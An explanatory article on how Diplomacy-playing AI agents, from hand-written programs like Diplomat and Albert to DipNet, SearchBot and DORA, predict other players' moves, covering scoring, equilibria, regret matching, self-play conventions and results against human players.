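# How Diplomacy-playing AI systems model other players' intentions

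## The game, and what it means to model another player's intentions

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer devised it in 1954 and published it in 1959. Each player commands the armies and fleets of one great power and tries to take a majority of the map's most important provinces. The game uses no dice. Players spend much of their time negotiating alliances and promising one another help, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

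Researchers have written programs to play Diplomacy since the 1980s. A chess program can assume that its opponent wants it to lose, but a Diplomacy program needs help from some of its rivals. It therefore has to predict which of them will help, which will stay out of the way and which will attack. People who build these programs often call this modeling the other players' intentions. The phrase covers several abilities, which a program can acquire in more than one way.

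### The rules

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centers. A power can maintain one unit, an army or a fleet, for each center it owns. Russia starts with four centers and the others with three, which leaves twelve neutral. A player who owns 18 centers wins outright.

Play begins in 1901, and each game year has two movement turns, spring and fall. On each turn, every player writes an order for each of their units. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighboring one, or support another unit's hold or move; a fleet can also carry an army across water. All players then reveal their orders at the same time.

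Every unit has the same strength, so support decides most fights. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example. France orders its army in Paris to move to Burgundy. If the German army in Munich holds, the French army takes Burgundy. If Germany has also ordered Munich to Burgundy, the two armies bounce and neither gets there. France can win the province by having its army in Marseille support the move, which makes it two against one. Italy can prevent this by attacking Marseille from Piedmont, which cuts the support, so the armies bounce again. Germany could not have kept France out of Burgundy without Italy's help. Units can also support other powers' units, so players have a lot to offer one another.

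In the standard game, called full-press, players negotiate in private before each movement turn, two at a time and about anything they like. In the no-press variant, also called gunboat, they may communicate only through their orders. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, describe players who propose an alliance by supporting someone's unit unasked, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland. If a game allows impossible orders, players can use those as messages too. For example, Russia might order its army in St. Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London, which that army cannot reach, as a hint that France should attack England.

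About 60% of the 156,468 human games that Paquette and his co-authors collected were draws, with no outright winner. AI researchers usually score draws with the sum-of-squares rule, which sets each player's share of the score to the square of their center count divided by the sum of all players' squared center counts.

Suppose a game stops with France on 10 centers, Turkey on 8, England on 6, and Germany and Russia on 5 each, with Austria and Italy eliminated. The squares of these counts are 100, 64, 36, 25 and 25, which add up to 250. France scores 100/250, or 40%, Turkey 25.6%, England 14.4%, and Germany and Russia 10% each. Under the older draw-size rule, all five survivors would get 20%. Seven identical players would average one seventh, about 14.3%, and researchers compare an agent's score with this figure. *DipLLM* (2025), a paper on a language model trained to play the game, still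 uses this baseline.

The shares always total 100%, so any gain in one player's share reduces someone else's, though not necessarily a neighbor's. If Turkey and England each take one center from France in the position above, Turkey rises to 33.2% and England to 20.1%. For that turn they want the same thing, though only one of them can eventually win. Game theorists call a game mixed-motive when the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

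### What a truce is worth

Suppose France and Germany have agreed to a truce, and France has one army on the German border. If the army stays on guard, nothing changes. It can also leave and capture an undefended center elsewhere. France then gains one center if Germany keeps the truce, but if Germany attacks, France loses two of its own centers, for a net loss of one.

Let *p* be the probability that Germany keeps the truce. Leaving the border gains France an average of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1), or 2*p* − 1 centers, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. France can expect to gain a fifth of a center by leaving if *p* is 60% and to lose a fifth if *p* is 40%. The break-even probability also depends on how much France could lose. If a German attack would leave France two centers down instead of one, *p* would have to exceed two thirds for leaving to be worthwhile.

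So the right order for France depends on how likely Germany is to choose each of its possible orders. France can't read this probability off the board and has to estimate it before seeing what Germany wrote. Germany is estimating a similar probability for France, and a conversation between them may change both.

Diplomacy programs do this sum on a larger scale, and it comes with some vocabulary. A policy is a probability distribution over the actions a player might take in a given situation, where an action means a full set of orders, one for each unit. Policy prediction is an agent's estimate of somebody else's policy; the *p* above is a small piece of one. Counting centers is a crude way to judge a position, so most modern agents use a value function, a learned estimate of the final score a player can expect from there. Put together, in the notation of Anthony and colleagues slightly simplified,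 the worth to player *i* of an action *a* is

Q(*a*) = average of V(position after *a* and *b*), with *b* drawn from the other players' predicted policies,

where V is player *i*'s value function and *b* stands for everyone else's orders. The action with the highest Q is the best response to the prediction.

No program can compute this exactly. A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, and Anthony and his co-authors put the number of legal combinations of all players' orders on a single turn between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴. Programs therefore sample a few promising actions and a few likely replies. The bigger problem is that a best response can be arbitrarily bad against players who don't behave as predicted. France's march, for example, is an excellent move if Germany acts as France predicted, but it could be a bad one otherwise.

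### Why an unbeatable strategy is not available

The best-known game-playing programs mostly avoided this problem. They did not need to predict their particular opponent because their games have two players and are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins, the other loses.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on the poker program Pluribus, explain why this matters. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, each player's equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, with equal chances for each option. No opponent can beat that on average, however clever they are or whatever they know about you. The same holds in any two-player zero-sum game that gives neither side a built-in advantage. Your opponent gains exactly what you lose in such a game, so their best reply is also the most damaging one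 for you. An equilibrium strategy does as well as possible against that reply, which guarantees you at least a tie on average.

Programs can also find such strategies without studying other players. In self-play, an agent improves by playing against copies of itself, and in finite two-player zero-sum games certain self-play algorithms provably converge to an equilibrium. With enough computing power, an agent trained this way can become unbeatable in these games.

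With more players, the argument fails for several reasons. Computing an equilibrium gets much harder, and Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that nobody knew an efficient general method. Even if players can compute an equilibrium, it may not help them. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players simultaneously pick spots on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player privately computes one and takes a position in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced, so the group will not be in equilibrium even though each player followed an equilibrium strategy. Diplomacy plausibly has the same problem with alliances. France and Germany against England may be a stable arrangement, and so may France and England against Germany, but France gains little by playing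 its part in one while its neighbors play theirs in the other.

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing plans alone. Two neighbors may still gain by changing plans together, and private negotiation exists largely so that they can form such coalitions.

Pluribus is a partial counterexample, since it beat elite professionals at six-player poker with a strategy built from self-play and didn't try to adapt to its opponents. But poker forbids collusion, and Anthony and colleagues note that players often fold early until only two remain. Two-player situations are rare in Diplomacy, and *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) calls cooperation "almost essential" to winning. The need for cooperation creates a problem unrelated to computing power, because an agent that has only played copies of itself may settle on habits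 that human allies find baffling, as Meta's researchers later found.

### Three things called intention modeling

If no strategy is safe against everybody, an agent has to know something about the others. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys how programs do this, in games and elsewhere. It defines a model broadly, as anything that takes part of an interaction's history and returns a prediction about another agent. The prediction can be about the agent's actions, goals or beliefs, and the survey treats these as separate problems with separate methods.

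Predicting actions is the least demanding kind of modeling. For the truce calculation, France only needs to know how likely Germany is to attack, not why. An agent could get a decent estimate by tallying what players did in similar positions. To test for this ability, researchers can compare an agent's forecasts with the orders people then gave. They can also look for moves that only make sense given a forecast, such as leaving a border open to a reliable neighbor but guarding it against an unreliable one.

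Inferring goals means working out what somebody is trying to achieve. If a German army arrives in the Ruhr, next to Belgium, Holland and Burgundy, an observer can ask which aim would make that move sensible. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark paper that reviews the psychology, describes a formal version of this reasoning called Bayesian inverse planning. Knowing the goal helps when circumstances change. Suppose Germany wants Belgium, and France then occupies it. An agent that had learned only what armies in the Ruhr usually do next would keep predicting the usual moves. One that had inferred the goal would expect Germany to attack Belgium from Holland or look for an ally to support the attack. It might also offer Belgium to Germany in exchange for peace. Signs that an agent is inferring goals therefore include forecasts that still hold when a route is blocked and offers that fit what the other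 player wants.

Representing beliefs is a further step, because people act on what they think is true. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) summarizes the standard psychological test: in a short story, one person leaves and another moves an object, and the test-taker has to say where the absent person thinks it is. Diplomacy produces such situations all the time because the talks are private. If England and France have secretly agreed to attack Germany, and Germany still counts France as a friend, an agent should predict that Germany will leave Munich undefended. An agent that confused its own knowledge with Germany's would expect a defense. A fair test would keep the board the same, change only what Germany has been told, and check whether the agent's forecast for Germany changes accordingly. Players also have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Germany has expectations about France,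 and France may have a view of what those are. Deliberate deception, in the ordinary sense, depends on this because the deceiver is trying to produce a particular false belief.

These abilities are hard to tell apart from a program's behavior alone. A program that had copied enough human games might correctly predict an undefended Munich because players of Germany who are friendly with France tend to leave it undefended, without representing anyone's beliefs. Conversely, *EnactToM* reports that several language models did substantially better at answering questions about what others believe than at completing tasks that required acting on that information. Papers about Diplomacy agents mostly use "intentions" to mean predicted actions. Action prediction is worth measuring, but it should not be taken as evidence of the other two abilities.

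### Where the ability can come from

An agent that predicts other players well must have got the ability from somewhere, and there are four main candidates.

The first is designed structure, which a programmer wrote into the system. It can be a rule that defines betrayal, or something much more abstract, such as an algorithm built on the assumption that every player prefers a higher score to a lower one.

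Imitation learning, also called behavioral cloning, builds a model of other players from records of human games. The program predicts a human player's orders from the position, and training adjusts it to make the actual orders more probable. The resulting policy plays roughly as people do, and it can also forecast Germany's orders by predicting what a typical human would do in Germany's place. It can pick up human quirks that a theory of good play would miss, such as the ill-judged betrayals and revenge for perceived slights that Paquette and colleagues mention. It does not need to represent why people do these things.

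Reward from play is the third candidate. In a mixed-motive game, an agent's score depends on what the others do, so reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) ought to favor agents that anticipate them. But in self-play, as noted earlier, the agent only learns to anticipate copies of itself.

Finally, a language model might pick up some understanding of how people behave from pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it by people discussing plans, promises and lies. How much it picks up is disputed. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reviews studies in which models passed written false-belief tests but failed after researchers made trivial changes that didn't affect the logic, which suggests that at least some of the success came from familiarity with the format.

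Real systems mix these. Cicero, the agent Meta entered in full-press games against people in 2022, drew on all four. When a system mixes ingredients, good play alone does not show which one was responsible. Finding out requires comparisons in which a single ingredient is missing. The early programs come close to providing one, because they relied almost entirely on design.

### The hand-written agents

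Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann developed Diplomat, the most ambitious of the early programs, at the Hebrew University in the 1980s. An overview, *Diplomat, an Agent in a Multi Agent Environment*, says it differed from chess programs because it had to choose intermediate goals and then either explain them to possible allies or hide them. Its designers organized the program like a government, with a Prime Minister module and others named for a defense ministry, a foreign office, a military headquarters and an intelligence service, according to *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995).

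Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann (1989) explain how Diplomat handled an offer in *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations*. Diplomat negotiated with people in a formal language of declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. If Turkey proposed that Russia help it into Serbia, for example, Diplomat looked for complete plans that fitted the proposal, estimated what each side would gain from them, and compared them with its other options. It also stored beliefs about the other players, including estimates of how loyal they were and how willing to take risks. It used the loyalty estimates in judging whether a partner would keep a deal. This judgment corresponds to *p* in the truce example, and Diplomat made it using rules that three programmers wrote over three years in more than 10,000 lines of code.

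Kraus and colleagues examined 63 agreements that Diplomat signed and found that in 92% of them it correctly predicted whether its ally intended to keep the deal. They do not report how many of the deals the allies kept. If the allies kept nine in ten, a program that always predicted they would do so would have been right 90% of the time. Kraus and colleagues also report that Diplomat played better than an experienced human. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Anthony and his co-authors three decades later that programs were still far weaker than people even at the simpler no-press game.

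Daniel Loeb's Bordeaux Diplomat estimated loyalty even more explicitly. According to *DarkBlade* (Ribeiro, Mariano and Seabra Lopes, 2009), it kept a "Friendliness Matrix", which recorded how large a gain it would take to tempt each power to stab another (players' term for attacking someone who thought you were an ally). The paper also describes an early program that did learn, the LA Diplomat, which worked out the value of patterns on the board by playing against itself. It discovered some of the standard openings, but also learned to give high values to some moves that made no sense.

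D-Brane, a later agent, relied on search. Paquette and colleagues describe it as using branch-and-bound, which discards whole groups of options that provably cannot beat the best found so far. They describe DipBlue, another rule-based program, as negotiating and reasoning about trust.

Albert, by the hobbyist Jason van Hal, was the leading program for no-press Diplomacy before 2019. It starts with candidate sets of orders for every power and repeatedly adjusts the probability of each set based on what the other powers seem likely to do. Albert thus predicts other players' policies without any learning or data from human games. On *About the AI*, his page about the program, van Hal writes that it often guesses his moves even when he thinks he is being tricky.

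Albert can also negotiate, in a symbolic language that hobbyists developed for Diplomacy programs, and van Hal's notes on this, *Coding Press*, show how much of its behavior he designed. If another power moves a unit into a province where Albert has a unit or a center, Albert treats the move as an act of war that breaks any peace agreement and cancels every other deal between them. An alliance carries no obligations that Albert can check, so Albert's rules don't treat a partner who promises to join a war and then stays out as having broken the deal. Albert is always honest with allies and neutrals, but it may lie to enemies. It begins each game with a random disposition to deceit, and when an enemy makes a proposal that it would honestly refuse, a further random number may make it accept falsely. This may well mislead a human opponent, but the procedure van Hal describes takes no account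 of what the opponent will believe.

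## DipNet and SearchBot: predicting players by copying human games

Albert's predictions came from rules that van Hal wrote. In 2019 Paquette and colleagues built DipNet, the first Diplomacy agent to learn its predictions from a large collection of human games. A year later researchers at Facebook (now Meta) built SearchBot by adding a search procedure to a similar imitation model. Both agents play the no-press game, so their only information about other players comes from the board and the orders.

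### DipNet

The DipNet collection includes 33,279 no-press games and 105,266 full-press games. Most of the people DipNet learned to imitate had therefore been talking to one another, but the collection contains only the orders they gave afterwards, not their messages.

DipNet's neural network receives the current state of each province, including which unit is there and who owns the supply center. It also receives the orders from the previous movement turn, encoded to help identify friends and enemies. If an army in Marseille supported a move from Paris to Burgundy, for instance, the input records who gave the support, who received it and whose unit or supply center was in Burgundy. Paquette and his co-authors found that one turn of past orders was enough to infer the current relationships between the powers.

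The network passes information between neighboring provinces sixteen times, so an order in one part of the map can depend on events in another. It then chooses orders one unit at a time, giving each legal order a probability that depends on the orders it has already chosen. The power's name is one of the inputs, so the same network works for all seven powers.

In games held out of training, DipNet's top choice matched the human order for 61.3% of units when it was given the person's orders for earlier units in the sequence. Without those orders, it matched 47.5% of units and got a power's complete set of orders right 23.5% of the time. An untrained network restricted to legal orders matched 6.6% of units when given the earlier units' orders. Removing the previous turn's orders from DipNet's input lowered the 61.3% only to 60.3%, so most of the forecast came from the position itself. The previous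 turn's orders mattered more for coordination. Without them, accuracy on support orders for the sixteenth unit in the sequence fell from 32.2% to 25.9%.

An imitation model also copies habits that have nothing to do with strategy. Anthony and colleagues trained an improved version of the network and found that it sometimes ordered all its units to hold for many turns in a row, the same pattern that appears in the records when people abandon a game.

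DipNet was nevertheless much stronger than the hand-written agents. One DipNet playing against six copies of Albert won 28.9% of 208 games outright. One Albert playing against six DipNets won 5.8% of games and was defeated in 81.3%. In 2025, *DipLLM* still used DipNet to generate training games and to model human play.

### Support between players

Supporting another power's unit is the main way to cooperate in a no-press game, so Paquette and his colleagues counted how often players did it. They call these orders cross-power supports and count one as effective if the attack or defense would have failed without it.

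| Games | Cross-power supports, as a share of all supports | Effective ones, as a share of cross-power supports |
|---|---|---|
| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| People, public messages only | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| People, full-press | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

People supported each other about as often in no-press games, where they couldn't talk, as in full-press games, where they could talk privately. But their support was three times as likely to decide the outcome in full-press games. Multiplying the two columns gives about 34 effective cross-power supports per thousand support orders in full-press games, 11 in no-press games and 7.5 for DipNet.

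The last row describes a version that the team trained further by reinforcement learning, starting from the imitation model and playing about a million steps against copies of itself. The reward was an average of two parts. The model gained or lost a point with each center it gained or lost during the game, and at the end 34 points went to an outright winner or, in a draw, were split in proportion to centers. After this training, DipNet supported other powers more often but less usefully, and effective supports fell to about 5 per thousand. Paquette and colleagues concluded that self-play had weakened the coordination the model had learned from people.

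Their measure has a weakness, because a support that changes nothing on the board may still signal friendship. Anthony and colleagues counted a support as successful if the other power made the matching move, whether or not it needed the help. By this standard, an agent trained with the same reinforcement learning method offered support less often than the imitation model, but its support succeeded more often. However, it was at peace with its neighbors significantly less of the time. The evidence that self-play made the agents more hostile is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them worse at supporting each other.

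Self-play training did not make DipNet much stronger either. In a tournament with randomly mixed agents, the two versions had nearly equal ratings. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the self-play version as weaker among human-imitating agents. This seems inconsistent with tests by Gray and colleagues, in which the self-play version averaged 18.9% against six copies of the imitation version, compared with the 14.3% expected of an equal player. One imitation version against six self-play copies did much worse, at 6.7%. A player who expects human habits of cooperation does badly if nobody else has them. This problem was more severe with DORA, a later agent trained without human games.

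### How SearchBot chooses its orders

SearchBot starts with an imitation model called the blueprint, which Gray and his co-authors trained on 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy. They used only the orders of players with above-average ratings, whereas DipNet's creators had selected powers that finished with at least seven centers. Gray and colleagues point out that DipNet's filter is reasonable for an agent that only chooses its own moves, but a searching agent must also predict players who are about to lose.

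On each turn, SearchBot lists the actions to which the blueprint assigns the highest probability for each of the seven powers. It usually lists five per unit, so a power with four units gets twenty candidates. SearchBot then treats the turn as a small game in which each power picks one candidate. To evaluate a combination of picks, it has the blueprint play all seven powers for another two or three movement turns and applies a value function to the resulting position.

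SearchBot solves this small game by regret matching, a method that had already worked well in poker. It simulates the turn repeatedly. After each round, it calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than the player's current mix of actions, given what the others did. An action's regret is the running total of these differences. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, all actions are equally likely.

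In the truce between France and Germany, for example, suppose France again gets 1 or −1 for leaving the border and 0 for guarding it. Germany gets 2 for attacking an unguarded border, −1 for attacking a guarded one, and 0 for keeping the truce.

| Round | Chance France leaves | Chance Germany attacks | Orders drawn | France's regrets afterwards (guard / leave) | Germany's regrets afterwards (keep / attack) |
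|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | leave, keep | −0.5 / 0.5 | −1 / 1 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | leave, attack | 0.5 / 0.5 | −3 / 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | guard, attack | 1 / 0 | −2 / 1 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | guard, attack | 1 / −1 | −1 / 1 |

In round 1, Germany happens to keep the truce. Leaving was worth 1 to France and guarding 0, so France's even mix was worth 0.5. France's regret for leaving rises by 0.5 and its regret for guarding falls by 0.5. France therefore leaves for certain in round 2, and Germany attacks. Guarding would have been one center better, so the two regrets are now equal. By round 4 France always guards. Germany is now attacking a guarded border, and after a few more rounds Germany's regret for keeping the truce becomes positive too.

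Over many rounds, the average chances approach this example's Nash equilibrium, in which France leaves one third of the time and Germany attacks half the time.

SearchBot runs between 256 and 4,096 rounds with all seven powers, which takes roughly 2 to 20 minutes per turn. It gives later rounds more weight and draws its actual orders from the probabilities in the last round. The probabilities for the other six powers are its forecasts of their orders.

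With seven players, regret matching is only guaranteed to approach something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Gray and colleagues checked the small games numerically and found that the average policies still came close to a Nash equilibrium. They also averaged the results of separate runs, which would have revealed the problem in the Lemonade Stand Game, where each player computes a different equilibrium. These averages were about as close to equilibrium as the individual runs, so the equilibria found in different runs appear to have been compatible.

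### Results against people and against exploiters

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, with an average score of 26.6% from 16 wins, 43 draws and 57 losses. It ranked 17th of 901 no-press players on the site's Ghost-Rating, which accounts for opponents' strength. The researchers fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of play, so these results come from several versions. Against six copies of DipNet, SearchBot averaged 51.1% and the blueprint without search averaged 20.2%, so most of the improvement over DipNet came from search.

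People who met SearchBot regularly might learn its weaknesses, so Gray and his co-authors also estimated its exploitability, which is how much an opponent gains by playing the best response to six copies of the agent. SearchBot was too slow to train an opponent against, so they trained a fast imitation of it and used reinforcement learning to find a strategy that beat the imitation. This exploiter averaged a score of at least 42%, about 28 percentage points more than an equally strong player would get. A similar exploiter averaged at least 54% against the blueprint. The real SearchBot is probably harder to exploit than its imitation, but these experiments did not measure the difference.

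The team also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to play repeatedly against six copies of each agent. In 35 games per agent, the two experts scored an average of 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. All their points against SearchBot came from the five games in which they played France. Gray and colleagues call the agent "unexploitable by expert humans". Two players and 35 games are limited evidence for that claim, though the drop from 22.5% to 5.7% is large.

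### What the agents assume about other players

Neither agent keeps a record of individual players. The blueprint is a single policy that represents all players with above-average ratings, and its inputs go back only to the last movement turn. Suppose Turkey has been Russia's loyal ally for six years in one game, while in another it betrayed Russia three years ago and has since made peace. If the board and the latest orders are the same, SearchBot makes the same forecast for both games. If half of all players would attack from that position, the blueprint should put the chance of an attack at about 50%, even if this particular Turkey has given every sign that it won't attack.

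The short memory also affects how SearchBot evaluates a stab. It searches only the current turn and assumes that everybody will follow the blueprint afterwards, so it accounts for the harm of making an enemy only if that harm appears in the blueprint's next few moves or in the value function. Gray and colleagues noticed that SearchBot sometimes kept attacking players whose help it needed to stop a leader from winning. They suggest that the network's input may include too little history to predict how people respond to being attacked. They also confirmed a simpler cause in some positions, where none of the sampled actions could have prevented the loss.

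Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of the games. He gave SearchBot 2 out of 10 for one in which it played France and kept attacking Germany while another player went on to win easily. In a different game, he thought SearchBot, playing Russia, and a human playing Turkey had successfully signaled an alliance, though copying human orders may be enough to produce such signals.

Search adds the assumption that all seven players are calculating. Gray and his co-authors tested an alternative, BRBot, which assumes that the others simply follow the blueprint and plays the best response. Against six blueprints, BRBot averaged 69.3% and SearchBot only 52.7%. But BRBot got 11.1% against six SearchBots, while SearchBot got 17.2% against six BRBots. Treating others as calculating therefore lowers the score against players who act out of habit, but gives some protection against players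 who don't.

A sample search of the opening turn shows how much this assumption can change a forecast. The blueprint gave a probability of about 62% to Turkey sending its fleet to the Black Sea and its armies to Constantinople and Bulgaria. Search reduced this to 3%, although the predicted score for these orders was only about one percentage point lower than if the army in Smyrna went to Armenia instead. Search also reduced the probability of France ordering all its units to hold from 4% to zero, even though some people do end up with this terrible opening because they forget to send in their orders.

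In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) later measured the problem on a larger scale. They found that search of this kind predicted human orders much less accurately than plain imitation did, and that it was worse at predicting weak players than strong ones. Search had made the agent better at Diplomacy, and Meta's later algorithm piKL was designed to keep that gain without the loss in predictive accuracy.

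## DORA: learning with no human games

DipNet and SearchBot learned what to expect of other players from records of human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, the first no-press agent to learn the game without such records. Its neural networks start with random weights, and it gets a reward only for the game's result, not for capturing centers along the way. Anything DORA learned about other players came from playing against copies of itself.

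DORA is therefore the most direct test so far of what reward produces in a mixed-motive game, although the researchers still supplied the rules and a search procedure that, like SearchBot's, treats every player as calculating.

### How DORA learns

DORA has a value network, which scores positions, and a policy proposal network, which suggests actions. On every turn of a training game, DORA samples 250 actions for each power from the proposal network and keeps up to 50 of the most likely. It then runs 256 rounds of regret matching on these candidates, using the value network to score the positions they would lead to. Each copy of DORA usually draws its orders from the probabilities this produces, but about one time in ten it picks a candidate at random, which adds variety to the games.

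SearchBot searches only when it plays, whereas DORA also learns from its searches. Training adjusts the proposal network to make the actions that the search favored more probable. It also moves the value of the current position *s* toward the average value of the positions that the search expects next:

new V(*s*) = (1 − α) × old V(*s*) + α × average of V(next position),

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose the network gives France 20% in some position. The search finds a 60% chance of reaching a position worth 30% and a 40% chance of reaching one worth 10%, for an average of 22%. With α at 0.1, France's value rises to 20.2%. When a game ends, the actual result takes the place of an estimate, and over many games this information spreads back to earlier positions. The values come to describe how a position turns out if copies of DORA play on from it.

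DORA can't learn to play an action that the proposal network never suggests. In one test game, an earlier version of the agent had a French army in Tyrolia, next to Austria's centers, and rated its position highly. Only two of Austria's more than four million valid actions would dislodge the army and leave it nowhere useful to go. The agent had considered neither, but human opponents quickly found them.

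DORA uses a method called double oracle to find good actions missing from its candidate list. After solving the small game, it looks for an action outside the list that would do better against the solution, adds it and solves the game again. DORA can't check millions of actions, so it generates about a thousand by altering good ones. To do this, it picks a random place on the map and changes the orders of the player's units around it. This relies on another human design choice, the assumption that nearby units are the ones that need to coordinate. In the two-player game, these local changes improved the final agent much more than testing random actions did.

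### Superhuman with two players

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on France vs. Austria, a popular variant with the usual map and rules but only two powers. Five leading players of the variant, including the top-ranked player on webDiplomacy, played 26 games against it after practicing as much as they wanted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which wins only about a third of games between equally strong agents. Subtracting an estimate of how lucky DORA had been in its random choices of orders lowered its overall average from 87% to 78%, still far above the humans' average.

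The two-player game is zero-sum, so no opponent could exploit an equilibrium strategy, but DORA did not reach one. An opponent trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for new actions during play. These results revealed large weaknesses that the experts did not find.

### Seven players

The team then trained DORA on the full seven-player game. For comparison, they used a similar method to train a second agent, which started from networks trained on human games and kept using the original imitation model to propose actions during training. The table gives average sum-of-squares scores, where 14.3% means equal strength.

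| Other agent | One DORA against six of them | One of them against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Human-started agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA from a second training run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

Neither general weakness nor general strength explains DORA's results. One SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs, but one DORA scored only 11.0% against six SearchBots. Against six DipNets, DORA scored above average, while SearchBot scored 49.4%.

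The last row compares two DORAs that were trained by the same method and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Each did badly among copies of the other. Human habits can't explain this result, because neither agent was trained on human games. Bakhtin and his co-authors concluded that self-play had led the two runs to different equilibria, each of which works only if most other players follow it too.

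### Two conventions

Suppose, for example, that a German army holds Belgium without support, and a French army and an English fleet are each next to it. France and England can drive the Germans out if either one attacks with the other's support. If both attack, neither has enough strength, and if both give support, nobody moves. Assume France and England mainly want to weaken Germany, so success is worth 1 to each of them whoever takes the province.

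| | England supports | England attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks** | 1 for each | 0 for each |
| **France supports** | 0 for each | 1 for each |

If England supports with probability *q*, attacking is worth *q* to France and supporting is worth 1 − *q*, so France should attack whenever *q* is above one half. Likewise, England should support whenever France attacks more than half the time. If early training happens to produce an England that supports 55% of the time, France learns to attack more often, which makes support more rewarding for England. Before long France always attacks and England always supports. Another training run might start with a slight tendency the other way and end with France always supporting.

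Both results are Nash equilibria, and both earn the maximum score in self-play. But if a France from the first run meets an England from the second, both attack and always fail. Each agent wrongly expects the other to act like its training partners, whose moves it predicts perfectly. More training wouldn't help, because each agent already earns the maximum score against its own copies. If human players of England support 90% of the time, a France from the first run would succeed in 90% of its games with people, and a France from the second run would succeed in 10%. Self-play provides no information about which convention people use.

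Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. Anthony and colleagues point out that equilibrium strategies in these games are interchangeable, so a player can use one from any equilibrium and keep the same guarantee.

The same failure has been measured in simpler games. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) uses a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play scored the full point with each other but failed completely with agents from other runs, which had settled on different levers. The paper's method instead trains agents to treat the nine identical levers as interchangeable, so they all choose the 0.9 lever, the only one that differs from the rest. This needs no human data, but by 2022 nobody had shown that such methods could compete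 with people in a game as large as Diplomacy.

### DORA against people

The agents in the seven-player table either only imitate people or began their training by imitating them. In their 2022 tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues entered a version of DORA in 50 games, each with six human players. Its average score was 13%, with a standard error of 3 points, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. An agent that played a best response to a model of human play averaged 23%.

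Scores in a game add up to 100%, so DORA's human opponents must have averaged about 14.5%. DORA was therefore roughly average among players who ranged from beginners to experts. That is a poor result for a method that beat the world's best players of the two-player game, but less poor than the scores among artificial agents suggest.

Three experts each reviewed seven of DORA's games without knowing which agent had played them. One wrote that DORA tried to cooperate but "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do". As Turkey, for example, it repeatedly left itself open to Russia as though Russia would not attack. This expert also thought DORA failed to allow for vindictiveness. Another noted that it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. In self-play, a copy of DORA has no reason to take revenge unless revenge raises its expected score,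 so these complaints fit the idea that DORA had learned to predict itself.

But the experts also criticized mistakes that had little to do with predicting people. One mentioned "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone", and another called DORA's opening as Russia "bonkers". Seven-player training took much more computation than two-player training, so the original researchers had used smaller networks and applied double oracle only later in training. Some of DORA's weakness against people may come from incomplete learning rather than from conventions that differ from human ones.

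Bakhtin and his colleagues tested DORA's predictions more directly. In about 630 human games kept out of training, they measured how often DORA's network gave the highest probability to the action the person had taken. DORA did far worse than an agent trained to stay close to human play, and its predictions moved away from human behavior as training continued.

### What starting from human games gained

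A year before DORA, Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind had tried to combine the benefits of human games and self-play. Their method, best response policy iteration, starts with policy and value networks that imitate people. On each turn of a training game, it draws two sets of orders for the other players from an existing policy, and sixteen candidate actions for the player it is choosing for. It tries every candidate against both sets, scores the resulting positions with the value network and chooses the candidate with the highest average score. The networks then learn to predict these choices and the results of the games, and the process repeats.

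An agent that always responds to its latest version can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors. To avoid this, the strongest variant, FPPI-2, draws the other players' orders from randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. This approximates fictitious play, a classical method in which each player responds to the average of everyone's past behavior.

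One FPPI-2 agent averaged 19.4% against six DipNets, while one DipNet averaged 0.8% against six FPPI-2 agents. DipNet's self-play version averaged 15.1% against six DipNets. Anthony and his co-authors split draws equally among the survivors, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the DORA table. Compared with the imitation model, the new agents supported other powers' attacks more often and their defenses less often, and they spent less time at peace. They also remained exploitable, and the best exploiter won 48% of the time.

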